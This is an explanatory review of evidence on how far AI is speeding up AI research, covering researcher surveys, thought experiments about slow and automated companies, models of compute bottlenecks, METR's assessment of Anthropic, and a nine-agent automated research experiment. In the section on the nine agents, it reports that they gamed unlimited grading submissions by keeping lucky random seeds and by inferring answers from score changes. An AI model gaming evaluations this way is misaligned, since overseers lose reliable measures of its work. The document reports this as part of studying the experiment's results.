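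Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Computing power came up as a limit in 11 interviews. Some participants saw it as an engineering problem that companies could solve by building more, and others as a physical barrier to explosive growth. Researchers at leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics were more likely to expect major obstacles. A sample drawn only from companies, like Forethought's, may therefore lean towards high estimates. Field and colleagues asked mainly about risks and governance, so their study has no comparable estimates of speed-ups.

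Forecasters have been more cautious. In August 2025, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting many kinds of events. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the specialists gave a median probability of 20%, and the superforecasters 8%, that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two. All five of Forethought's interviewees expected at least a threefold speed-up over some period, but they had been told to assume that AI already did all the work, while the forecasters also had to judge whether AI would reach that point.

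### From thirty times the speed to seven times the progress

The interviews combine speed with copies, so they can't show how much speed alone contributes. Kokotajlo and Lifland tried to separate the two. They reasoned that a researcher who thinks thirty times faster has only a thirtieth as much computing power for each hour of thought. If researchers could say how much a shortage of computing power would slow them down, their answers would also show how much they would gain from thinking faster.

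In an informal poll, six AI safety researchers estimated how fast they would make progress with a tenth of their computing power, and the median answer was 60% of their usual speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40%, because research at leading companies relies more on large experiments, and estimated that a thirtieth of the computing power would leave 22%. Thirty times the speed at 22% of the efficiency gives about seven times the progress. Starting from the poll's median of 60% would have given about fourteen times.

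A shortage of chips isn't quite the same as faster thinking, though. A person who loses nine tenths of her chips can still run one small experiment as quickly as before, but she can't run as many at once. To a researcher who thinks thirty times faster, even the smallest experiment seems to take thirty times as long. The sevenfold estimate may therefore be too high for research that requires many experiments in sequence.

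Kokotajlo and Lifland started from seven to forecast the figure for AI that matches the best researchers. They multiplied by 3 for having thirty times as many workers and by 2.5 for making everyone as good as the best, then made a deduction because copies are less diverse than people, which gave 26. They also made a second estimate, starting from the interviews' typical answer of 5. They doubled it to get a figure for software alone, because about half of recent progress came from bigger training runs, and then multiplied by 2.5 for ability, which gave 24.

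The two results agree closely, but they share the factor of 2.5 and both rest on a handful of opinions. A third method, multiplying the gains from all the ways AI might help, gave 417, which Kokotajlo and Lifland rejected as too high. Forethought has since used the interviews' scenario of thirty copies at thirty times human speed to define full automation in a model of a software intelligence explosion.

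### Three imaginary companies

To estimate the gain from another direction, Greenblatt and Lifland compared three imaginary companies with the same total computing power.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their ability | Median at a leading company | Similar to today's leading companies after rapid hiring | World's 100 best |
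| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

AutomatedCorp represents one calendar year at a company whose AI researchers think fifty times as fast as people. The year would feel like fifty years to them, and the same chips would seem to do a fiftieth as much work per day. SlowCorp represents the same year at a company whose employees think a fiftieth as fast as people.

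The argument has three premises:

1. SlowCorp would make far less progress than NormalCorp. Greenblatt, the main author, guessed that NormalCorp would match SlowCorp's entire output in at most a tenth of its year, or about five weeks.
2. Going from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp improves the workforce at least as much as going from SlowCorp to NormalCorp. Researchers get fifty times more time in both cases, and their number grows fiftyfold instead of fivefold.
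3. Human speed isn't a special point beyond which better labour stops helping.

If all three hold, AutomatedCorp should improve its algorithms at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp, and Greenblatt's best guess was twenty times as fast. Someone who thinks SlowCorp would do nearly as well as NormalCorp can consistently reject this conclusion, but has to defend that view of SlowCorp.

The argument already allows for the difficulty of managing a large workforce. Greenblatt and Lifland assumed that five times as many people (from 800 to 4,000) are worth $5^{0.7}$ times as much, and that fifty times as many (from 4,000 to 200,000) are worth $50^{0.3}$ times as much. Both factors are a little over 3. Each step in the table therefore raises effective labour about 160-fold, before counting ability. A tenfold gain from that increase would mean that progress grows a little more slowly than the square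 root of labour, so the estimate already includes steep diminishing returns.

One commenter still preferred ten to twenty, because a thousand research groups might find the same 20 insights fifty times over. Trammell similarly argues that, in research generally, a second team that repeats the first team's work adds almost nothing. Greenblatt agreed that such duplication could be a serious problem in practice, but replied that AutomatedCorp would also have faster and better researchers.

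Much of the estimated gain may come from better researchers instead of faster ones. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as the best, compared with everyone being as good as the median. The median answer was 6.25 times. Kokotajlo and Lifland placed today's companies halfway between the two, a factor of 2.5 from each. If that is right, better researchers account for a factor of 2.5 in Greenblatt's tenfold gain, which leaves a factor of 4 for the speed and number of researchers together. If the gain is instead twentyfold, which is his best guess, that leaves a factor of 8.

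### What would hold SlowCorp back

SlowCorp has 625,000 H100s for every employee. NormalCorp has 2,500, and AutomatedCorp has one. A commenter objected that SlowCorp would fail mainly because today's research methods suit companies like NormalCorp. If researchers had always been this slow, they would have built methods to match, automating far more of the search for good settings, spreading training runs over enough chips to finish in a day, and starting to use computing power for longer model reasoning a year or two earlier.

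The commenter thought the right comparison was with a SlowCorp that had developed in that world. It would still be slower than NormalCorp, but by a smaller factor, so the predicted gain for AutomatedCorp would also be smaller. If this SlowCorp were only four times slower, for example, the same reasoning would give a fourfold gain. The commenter couldn't estimate the real figure and concluded that the thought experiment gave no useful intuition.

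Greenblatt and Lifland answer a related objection by noting that computing power for AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold without making labour useless. That doesn't settle this objection because, as the commenter pointed out, the growth took years and researchers changed their methods along the way. AutomatedCorp would have to adapt too, but it would have decades' worth of thinking in which to do so. The objection is therefore a reason to doubt the tenfold figure, but it doesn't show that automation would disappoint.

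SlowCorp also has too little time for its training runs. A normal run to train a leading model takes more than a week, and fifty times as many chips wouldn't make it fifty times shorter. Greenblatt and Lifland told readers to ignore this problem. AutomatedCorp appears to have the opposite advantage, because fifty years leaves room for a five-year training run on 50,000 chips. In reality, the company would have to fit that run into a tenth of a calendar year on 2.5 million chips. Greenblatt and Lifland suggested imagining that each company has ten million chips, with SlowCorp's fifty times faster than normal and AutomatedCorp's fifty times slower.

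Another commenter said these effects were impossible to ignore and had become the main reason SlowCorp seemed so weak. This commenter proposed giving all three companies fifty years and the same 200,000 chips, and varying only how much of each year their staff work. SlowCorp's staff would work four hours a year, NormalCorp's one month a year, and AutomatedCorp's continuously. SlowCorp could then start a long training run at the end of each session and read the results a year later. The commenter expected it to achieve much more than the original SlowCorp, but still much less than AutomatedCorp. SlowCorp is therefore still at a disadvantage in this version, but the tenfold figure may no longer hold.

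People also need a while to get started on anything. Greenblatt and Lifland accepted that giving SlowCorp only a week therefore makes it look worse than slower thinking alone would, and suggested giving it two weeks instead. They added that fifty years might likewise be more than fifty times as useful as one year, since researchers would lose less time to starting up and switching tasks.

### When experiments take as long as before

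If every company has the same chips and the same running time, an experiment takes equally long at all three, which removes most of the distortion. For the eight-hour experiment, slowing researchers down changes the cycle time far more than speeding them up. The table extends that comparison to shorter and longer experiments. It shows how many cycles each company could complete in sequence in a year if each cycle needs 16 hours of thinking at human speed and everyone works around the clock. It ignores differences in staff numbers and ability.

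| Turnaround | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp | Gain from SlowCorp to NormalCorp | Gain from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half an hour | 11 | 531 | 10,700 | 49 | 20 |
| 8 hours | 11 | 365 | 1,053 | 34 | 2.9 |
| 160 hours | 9 | 50 | 55 | 5.5 | 1.1 |

The same imbalance appears in every row, and in any cycle that includes some waiting. If thinking is a share $\tau$ of NormalCorp's cycle, thinking fifty times more slowly makes the cycle longer by a factor of

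$$1 + 49\tau,$$

while thinking fifty times faster makes it shorter by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1 - 0.98\tau}.$$

SlowCorp would be ten times slower than NormalCorp if thinking took up only 18% of the cycle, but AutomatedCorp would then be just 1.2 times as fast as NormalCorp. For AutomatedCorp to be ten times as fast, thinking would have to take up 92% of the cycle, which would make SlowCorp 46 times slower. So if turnaround and the amount of thought per experiment both stay fixed, a tenfold slowdown at SlowCorp is almost no evidence about whether AutomatedCorp would be ten times as fast.

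The symmetry can return if researchers adjust how much they think about each experiment. In the earlier model of longer thinking, the progress from an experiment grows as $T^a$, where $T$ is the amount of thought put into it. The best pace of progress is then proportional to $s^a$, where $s$ is thinking speed. Thinking fifty times faster multiplies that pace by $50^a$, and thinking fifty times more slowly divides it by the same factor, which is 3.7 when $a$ is one third.

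Greenblatt's estimates look reasonable in this model. Without the effect of ability, his figures of 10 and 20 become a gain of 4 to 8 from about 160 times as much effective labour, which requires $a$ to be between 0.27 and 0.41. With $a$ in that range, people would do best to spend 6 to 11 hours thinking for every 16 hours of waiting. The learning-rate experiment, with 8 hours of thinking, fits this range, but that example was invented and real data could look quite different.

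In the model, AutomatedCorp would put 160 times as much thought into each experiment, so the learning-rate experiment would get about 32 working weeks of thought instead of one day. The experiment would still run overnight, and for the estimate to hold, its result would have to be worth four to eight times as much as before. That might be possible if the extra thought led to a much better idea than changing when the learning rate falls, but it seems unlikely if all of it went into choosing between two dates for that change.

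AutomatedCorp could also shorten its experiments. With sixteen hours of thinking per cycle, cutting turnaround from eight hours to half an hour would raise its output from 1,053 cycles a year to 10,700. The same change would raise NormalCorp's output only from 365 cycles to 531. Any method for getting useful results from very short experiments would therefore help fast researchers far more than people, and a company of people may not have bothered to look for one.

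### Could human speed be close to the limit?

The remaining objection is that the benefits of extra thought might run out not far above human speed. Greenblatt and Lifland replied with the story of the slow aliens, who think fifty times more slowly than people and could make the same objection about themselves. The aliens' best researchers are only as good as the median human at an AI company, but their computing power is similar to ours. When the aliens compare NormalCorp with AutomatedCorp, they imagine a change much like the one from their own research to ours. They could also argue that returns usually diminish, or that most industries need a balance of labour and equipment, but they would reach the wrong conclusion.

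The reply is effective against general arguments of that kind, and Greenblatt and Lifland don't claim more for it. They accept that a detailed analysis of how AI research works, or an experiment that varied the amount of labour, could show that people are closer to the limit than the aliens are. They doubt that anyone could do the analysis reliably, but they think that an experiment could work.

Even without an experiment, some evidence suggests that human researchers have already passed the stage at which labour alone holds research back. In his exchange with Greenblatt, Davidson pointed out that the aliens wouldn't have time to write code for all the experiments their chips could run, so they wouldn't be asking for more chips. Human researchers do ask for more, and one of Forethought's interviewees described a backlog of experiments waiting to run. Davidson still expected extra chips to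 help the aliens, who could use them for huge automated searches.

Better labour can still be useful when chips are scarce. Kokotajlo and Lifland note that AI companies pay very high salaries to their best researchers and keep hiring, so companies currently seem to value both more labour and more computing power. But salaries and requests for chips reflect the value of a little more labour or computing power, so they don't show what would happen if researchers were fifty times faster.

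Better research judgement may matter more than faster work. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a later forecasting model that Lifland helped to build, gives less and less weight to faster coding as a company runs short of computing power for experiments. Its fastest scenarios usually depend on AI getting better at choosing research directions and learning from experiments. On this view, AutomatedCorp's advantage in the slow-corporation argument comes more from its researchers' ability and less from the fifty years they have to work.

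We can't yet tell from existing data which of these possibilities is right. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of how well labour can replace computing power support opposite conclusions. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), a review of the evidence, reports no direct evidence on how much slow processes would hold back progress.

The uncertainty matters because the estimates fall on both sides of a threshold. Greenblatt thought that a software intelligence explosion would be likely if a company like AutomatedCorp sped up progress by more than about fifteen times. The interviewees' typical answer, which assumes fast copies of the company's present staff, converts to software progress about ten times faster, below that threshold. If every copy were as good as the company's best researcher, the figure would rise to 24, above it.

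## Measurements from AI-assisted and automated research

AI companies already use AI for much of their research, and Anthropic has published several figures on how much it helps. These range from less than two times to eight times, largely because they measure different things. A company can measure how much code its staff produce, how fast its researchers work, how many experiments they complete, or how quickly its models improve.

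In the learning-rate experiment, writing and debugging the code takes three of the cycle's 24 hours. If AI made that work eight times faster, it would take about 23 minutes. Total thinking time would fall from eight hours to 5.4, so the researcher would work 1.5 times as fast. The cycle would still take 21.4 hours, so she would complete only 12% more experiments. Model progress would speed up by less than 12%, because part of it comes from bigger training runs.

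### Eight times as much code

Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its contributors were merging eight times as much finished code into a shared codebase per day as in 2021–2024. They had merged 2.5 times as much as in 2021–2024 in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 times as much in the first quarter of 2026. Anthropic expects human review to become a bottleneck because of growth like this.

In April, the company had described the overall effect on its progress as "well short of" a sustained doubling. It said the gains were mostly in carrying out engineering work, with less effect on research judgement. An eightfold increase in code is compatible with a less than twofold increase in progress, as the learning-rate example shows.

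In a March 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff, the median estimate was that AI had increased their output fourfold. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from Redwood Research, asked the company to publish the survey question and how long people spent answering it. It also asked how large Anthropic's leaders thought the speed-up was.

Such surveys can be unreliable. METR (2026) concluded that a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. In METR's early-2025 trial, programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. AI tools have improved greatly since then, but the trial shows that people can be wrong even about whether a tool saves them time.

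### From code to researcher speed

In a July note for METR, Kwa (2026) used the eightfold figure to estimate serial researcher uplift, the factor by which all researchers would have to work faster to match the help they get from AI. He divided research work into coding and everything else. In the simplest version, a researcher's output is

$$Y = q_n^{\beta}\,q_o^{1-\beta},$$

where $q_n$ is the amount of code, $q_o$ is the amount of other work, and $\beta$ is the share of time that went into coding before AI. If the amount of code grows by a factor $M$ and the other work doesn't change, output grows by $M^\beta$. Kwa assumed that coding took half of researchers' time, so eight times as much code gives an uplift of $\sqrt{8}$, or 2.83.

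That version assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between code and other work. A lower elasticity would mean that extra code is of little use without more of the other work. In a more general version, if AI makes each hour of coding $g$ times as productive and $\sigma$ is the elasticity, the uplift is

$$U = \left[\beta g^{\sigma-1} + (1-\beta)\right]^{1/(\sigma-1)}.$$

Kwa didn't know $g$ or $\sigma$, but his model relates them to the increase in code by $M = g^\sigma/U^{\sigma-1}$. The table shows some combinations that fit the measured increase.

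| Elasticity | Coding speed per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift hardly changes because researchers move their time to wherever it is most useful. If extra code adds little, they spend less time coding, which leaves much more time for other work. Coding must then have become extremely fast for them to produce eight times as much code. If code can replace other work, they spend nearly all their time coding, so a smaller gain in code per hour is enough to produce the same eightfold increase.

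The close agreement is partly a coincidence. Near an elasticity of 1, changing it by a small amount $\Delta\sigma$ changes the logarithm of the uplift by about

$$\beta(1-\beta)\left[\frac{(\ln M)^2}{2} - \ln M\right]\Delta\sigma,$$

which is zero when $M = e^2$, or about 7.4. Eight is very close to that. If code output reached twenty times its old level, raising or lowering the elasticity by 0.5 would change the estimate by roughly a fifth.

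An elasticity of zero would mean that code and other work are useful only in fixed proportions. Sensible researchers would then at most double the amount of code they write, since even instant coding could only double the time available for everything else. Kwa therefore took the eightfold increase as evidence against such a strict bottleneck. But this inference depends on researchers choosing their tasks well, because they could write eight times as much code under a strict bottleneck if much of it added nothing to their research.

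AI may also write more lines for the same function. In METR's trial, ten developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when allowed to use AI, with a central estimate of 1.83. Dividing the eightfold increase by 1.83 leaves 4.4 times as much code. AI also probably helps less with important code than with routine code. Kwa's estimate that accounts for both effects is an uplift of 1.84 to 2.08.

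He doubted that longer code explained most of the increase, because AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code when output was only 2.5 times its old level. He was less sure how much of the new code was barely useful. At METR, he had seen people build things they would never have written by hand, such as a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks. If AI code were 1.5 times as long and half of it were worthless, the eightfold increase would shrink to 2.7-fold, and the uplift would fall to 1.6.

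In the other direction, Kwa's main calculation assumes that AI helps only with code. If it also made other work 1.3 times faster, the uplift would rise from 2.83 to 3.2. His central estimate was about 2.5, though he noted that others at METR disagreed. The model is strongest as evidence that eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as much research. It is much weaker evidence that the true uplift is above two.

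### From researcher speed to research progress

Even a researcher who works 2.8 times faster needs computing power to test ideas. Kwa converted his estimate into a speed-up for research as a whole with a formula he attributed to Greenblatt:

$$\text{research speed-up} = (\text{serial labour speed-up})^{0.55} \times (\text{compute growth})^{0.45}.$$

The exponents are rough guesses. Doubling researchers' speed alone makes research 1.46 times faster, doubling computing power alone makes it 1.37 times faster, and doubling both makes it twice as fast. With no extra computing power, Kwa's 2.83 becomes 1.77, and researchers would have to work 3.5 times faster to double the speed of research.

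Research progress is also only part of overall progress. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates that doubling the pace of model improvement would require algorithms to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast, if training computation grows at its usual rate. This implies that better algorithms normally contribute between half and two thirds of the improvement. The next table applies this range and Greenblatt's exponents to Anthropic's code figures, assuming that coding takes up half of researchers' time and that they get no extra computing power.

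| Quarter | Code output | Researcher uplift | Research speed-up | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last of 2025 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.1–1.2 |
| First of 2026 | 5.8 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 1.3–1.4 |
| Second of 2026 | 8.0 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.4–1.5 |

The first-quarter figures fit Anthropic's April statement that it was well short of a doubling. The staff's fourfold estimate doesn't conflict with it either, because it would mean that research was 2.1 times faster but overall progress only about 1.6 to 1.8 times faster.

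### Why the power law has no ceiling

Greenblatt's formula puts no upper limit on research speed. Under it, making researchers ten times faster always makes research 3.5 times faster. The cycle formula has a ceiling because it treats the thinking and waiting that each experiment requires as fixed. Greenblatt's formula instead assumes that researchers can always use extra thought to get more from the same computing power, for instance by choosing better experiments or making them shorter.

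If thinking takes up 55% of the cycle, the two formulas agree near human speed, because a 1% increase in thinking speed has the same effect in both. Their results gradually diverge at higher speeds. The last column of the table shows how much the waiting time per unit of progress would have to fall for the cycle formula to match the power law.

| Serial speed | Power law | Cycle formula | Necessary reduction in waiting |
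|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.1 times |
| 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.2 times |
| 10 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 2 times |
| 30 | 6.5 | 2.1 | 3.3 times |
| 100 | 12.6 | 2.2 | 6 times |

The formulas differ by less than 6% up to twice human speed, and by about 12% at Kwa's figure of 2.8 times. Above 4.3 times human speed, the power law gives a result higher than 2.2, the cycle formula's ceiling. If thinking took up a larger share of the cycle, the formulas would agree at a different speed but still differ at others. With a share of 80%, for example, they would agree at ten times human speed, but the cycle formula would give a higher figure at twice human speed and a lower one at thirty times.

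At thirty times human speed, the power law gives a 6.5-fold gain, close to the sevenfold gain that Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated. To reach a gain that large, a team whose thinking initially took up 55% of the cycle would have to make the same progress with less than a third of the waiting. Evidence from today's modest speed-ups can't show whether that is possible, because the two formulas give nearly the same answer over the range researchers have reached so far.

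Like Davidson's formula for weekly progress, the power law does not distinguish between using extra chips to finish runs sooner and using them to run more experiments in parallel.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Most of these figures are based on what people do at work, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, measured how quickly the models themselves were improving. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and held about fifteen interviews.

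METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the score had risen 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) since October 2025.

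The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the data, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's older models might have been better than their scores indicated, or that the company might tune its models to benchmarks less than others do. Mowshowitz notes that adding recent internal models raised an earlier estimate of about 1.7 to 1.9. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true speed-up were closer to 1.3 or 3.

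The finding also covers only tasks with clear answers. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it may not carry over to more complex work. If models now improve twice as fast at passing tests but more slowly at choosing research directions, the index could overstate how quickly AI is getting better at research.

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thought other factors probably played a part in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training computation didn't explain the acceleration. Its reasons for attributing so much to AI aren't public, because Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence" that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove information that could help other AI developers move faster.

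The 1.9-fold estimate for the year from October 2025 is higher than the estimates calculated from code, which are 1.1 to 1.2 at the start of that year and 1.4 to 1.5 by the second quarter of 2026. The difference may arise because code is a poor guide to how much AI helps with the rest of research. Anthropic may also have given its researchers more computing power, or its models may have improved more on benchmarks than in general.

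Anthropic's own estimates were already rising. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in a public document in August that AI was accelerating its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In a separate review of the document's section on automated research, METR found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its early-warning threshold by mid-July.

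### What a doubling implies about researchers

Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, estimated how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be. If algorithms are improving two to three times as fast, and labour and experiment compute matter about equally, labour must have become four to nine times as effective. She raised this to about ten times, a very uncertain estimate, because faster progress uses up the easier improvements sooner, so AI's help has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace.

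Anthropic staff informally reported a gain of about twelvefold. Cotra thought this matched her own estimate surprisingly well, but the match only weakly supports either one. Her estimate comes from a power law with no ceiling, and staff estimates have the same problems as earlier surveys. A twelvefold gain would also be more than four times Kwa's estimate from only a few months earlier.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argued that the calculation leaves out growth in experiment compute. If AI makes researchers $K$ times faster, the company has good reason to give them more computing power too, because otherwise they can't test all their new ideas. If it gives them $K$ times as much, Greenblatt's formula becomes

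$$K^{0.55} \times K^{0.45} = K.$$

Algorithms could then improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast if researchers were only 2.5 to 3 times faster, rather than about ten times faster. Faster labour would account for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. METR ruled out growth in training computation as the explanation, but that differs from growth in the computing power available for experiments.

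Tadepalli's split isn't a measurement either, because it depends on how much computing power Anthropic moved to research. Chips become more expensive when a company has to take them from training or paying customers, so Anthropic may have added fewer than $K$ times as many. Experiment compute was also growing before October 2025, so only faster growth than before could explain why progress accelerated.

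According to the cycle formula, if thinking took up 55% of each cycle before AI, faster thinking alone could make algorithms improve at most 2.2 times as fast. A 2.5-fold gain would need a thinking share of at least 60%, and a threefold gain would need at least two thirds. If Anthropic achieved such a gain with a smaller thinking share, it must have shortened its experiments, learned more from each of them or run more at once.

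METR published little evidence about which of these happened. It saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, but Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, adds that METR expected no significant bottleneck in experiment compute over the next twelve months. It also quotes an Anthropic researcher who felt limited by ideas and computing power, but no longer by code.

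These two statements can both be true if Anthropic keeps adding chips. Researchers would then always want more computing power, but the shortage would never become severe enough to slow the company down. Even with more chips, training runs would still have a minimum length, and some experiments would still have to run in sequence.

### Nine agents on one problem

Research done entirely by AI agents should be easier to measure, because a computer can record everything they do. One of the best-documented cases is Anthropic's April experiment on training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents, which worked in parallel and shared code and findings (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). The experiment used small models so that each training run would take less than two hours.

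The two people spent seven days tuning four existing methods and closed 23% of the performance gap. The agents closed 97% within five days. They worked a combined 800 hours, an average of 89 hours per agent, or about 3.7 days of continuous work. The total cost was about $18,000.

The elapsed times differed by only two days, with seven for the people and five for the agents. If the two people worked eight hours a day, their combined time was about 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' total. Nobody knows how long the people would have needed to reach 97%, or whether they would have reached it. The agents also began with the people's implementations of existing methods. The result shows that the agents found better methods than the people did, but it doesn't measure the agents' serial speed.

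The short runs were essential. In 89 hours, an agent could complete about 44 two-hour runs in sequence if it spent no time thinking between them. With the learning-rate experiment's sixteen-hour turnaround, it could complete only five. Nine agents could still have shared their results, but each would have had few chances to choose its next experiment based on an earlier result.

The agents did better when they could learn as they went along. When Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large set of specific ideas in advance, the results were much worse, partly because many ideas that sounded good failed in practice, and the agents wasted computing power on them that early results would have led them to use elsewhere. The agents also did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of planning, coding and training than when they could decide what to do next. When free to decide, they tended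 to test an idea's main assumption with a quick experiment that used little computing power before committing to a full training run.

When agents working in parallel chose their own starting points, they soon converged on a few kinds of method. Giving each agent a different, loosely described research direction led to faster progress and a higher final score. The convergence fits Trammell's concern that copies of one model share blind spots, although here a short instruction from a person was enough to reduce the problem.

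The 97% score calls for some caution because the agents could submit answers for grading as often as they liked. Some trained with many random starting values and kept whichever happened to score best. Others worked out correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. Anthropic's team had predicted none of these tricks, and limiting submissions stopped them only when the limit was extremely strict.

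Tests on new data are therefore more informative. Import AI (2026) reports that the best method closed 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on coding, which was still twice the human baseline. Another of the agents' methods worked on mathematics but failed on coding. In Anthropic's production training system, one of the methods improved Claude Sonnet 4's score by only 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

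That last test used a method that had closed 78% of the gap on the small models, so it doesn't show how the method that closed 97% would have done. Wen and colleagues suspected that they had failed to get a useful signal from the larger model, and they didn't test other ways of getting one. But if a team has to repeat much of its research at full scale, a five-day project on small models saves less time than it appears to. The agents also needed a problem that a program could grade, and Wen and colleagues expect designing such tests to become the main bottleneck.

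### Measuring the wait

None of the figures above shows what share of research time is spent waiting for experiments. A company could measure this by combining logs that most research teams already keep.

| Log | What it records | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Chip scheduler | When each job is submitted, starts and ends | Queueing and running time |
| Evaluation system | When tests start and end | Evaluation time |
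| Code repository | When people and agents change, review and merge code | Part of the coding and review time |
| Agent transcripts | When a model writes text and when it waits for a program | Thinking time and serial speed |
| Experiment records | Which results led to which later experiments | Sequential rounds and the critical path |

A run delays the project only if it is on the critical path, so in addition to the scheduler's log, the company needs to know which decisions depended on which results. It also has to record when someone first reads a result, which the log doesn't show.

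Such records could help distinguish the two formulas. Suppose that thinking takes up 55% of the cycle at human speed and that researchers become 2.8 times faster. If each experiment still requires the same amount of thought and waiting, waiting will rise from 45% of the cycle to 70%, and to 89% at ten times human speed. If researchers instead use their extra speed to think more about each experiment, as in the earlier power-law model, waiting can stay at 45%. Shorter experiments could also keep it there, but then the number of completed experiments would rise.

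Some of this evidence already exists. Researchers have published data on training jobs at ByteDance, at Meta and in the Acme datacenter, but not on how long people spent thinking between those jobs. Safdar and Saadeldin estimate that their agent waited for about 90% of a ten-week project, which covers both jobs and thinking, but only for a single agent working on one image-recognition system. Wen and colleagues kept detailed logs of their agents' work, but their published account doesn't divide the 800 hours between thinking and waiting.

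No leading AI company appears to publish the share of research time it spends waiting. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes measurements of how much of its research AI carries out, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Knowing how many chips go to experiments would help explain the queues, but it wouldn't show how long anyone waits for a result. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems and data, so they could calculate the share of time spent waiting without publishing the experiments.
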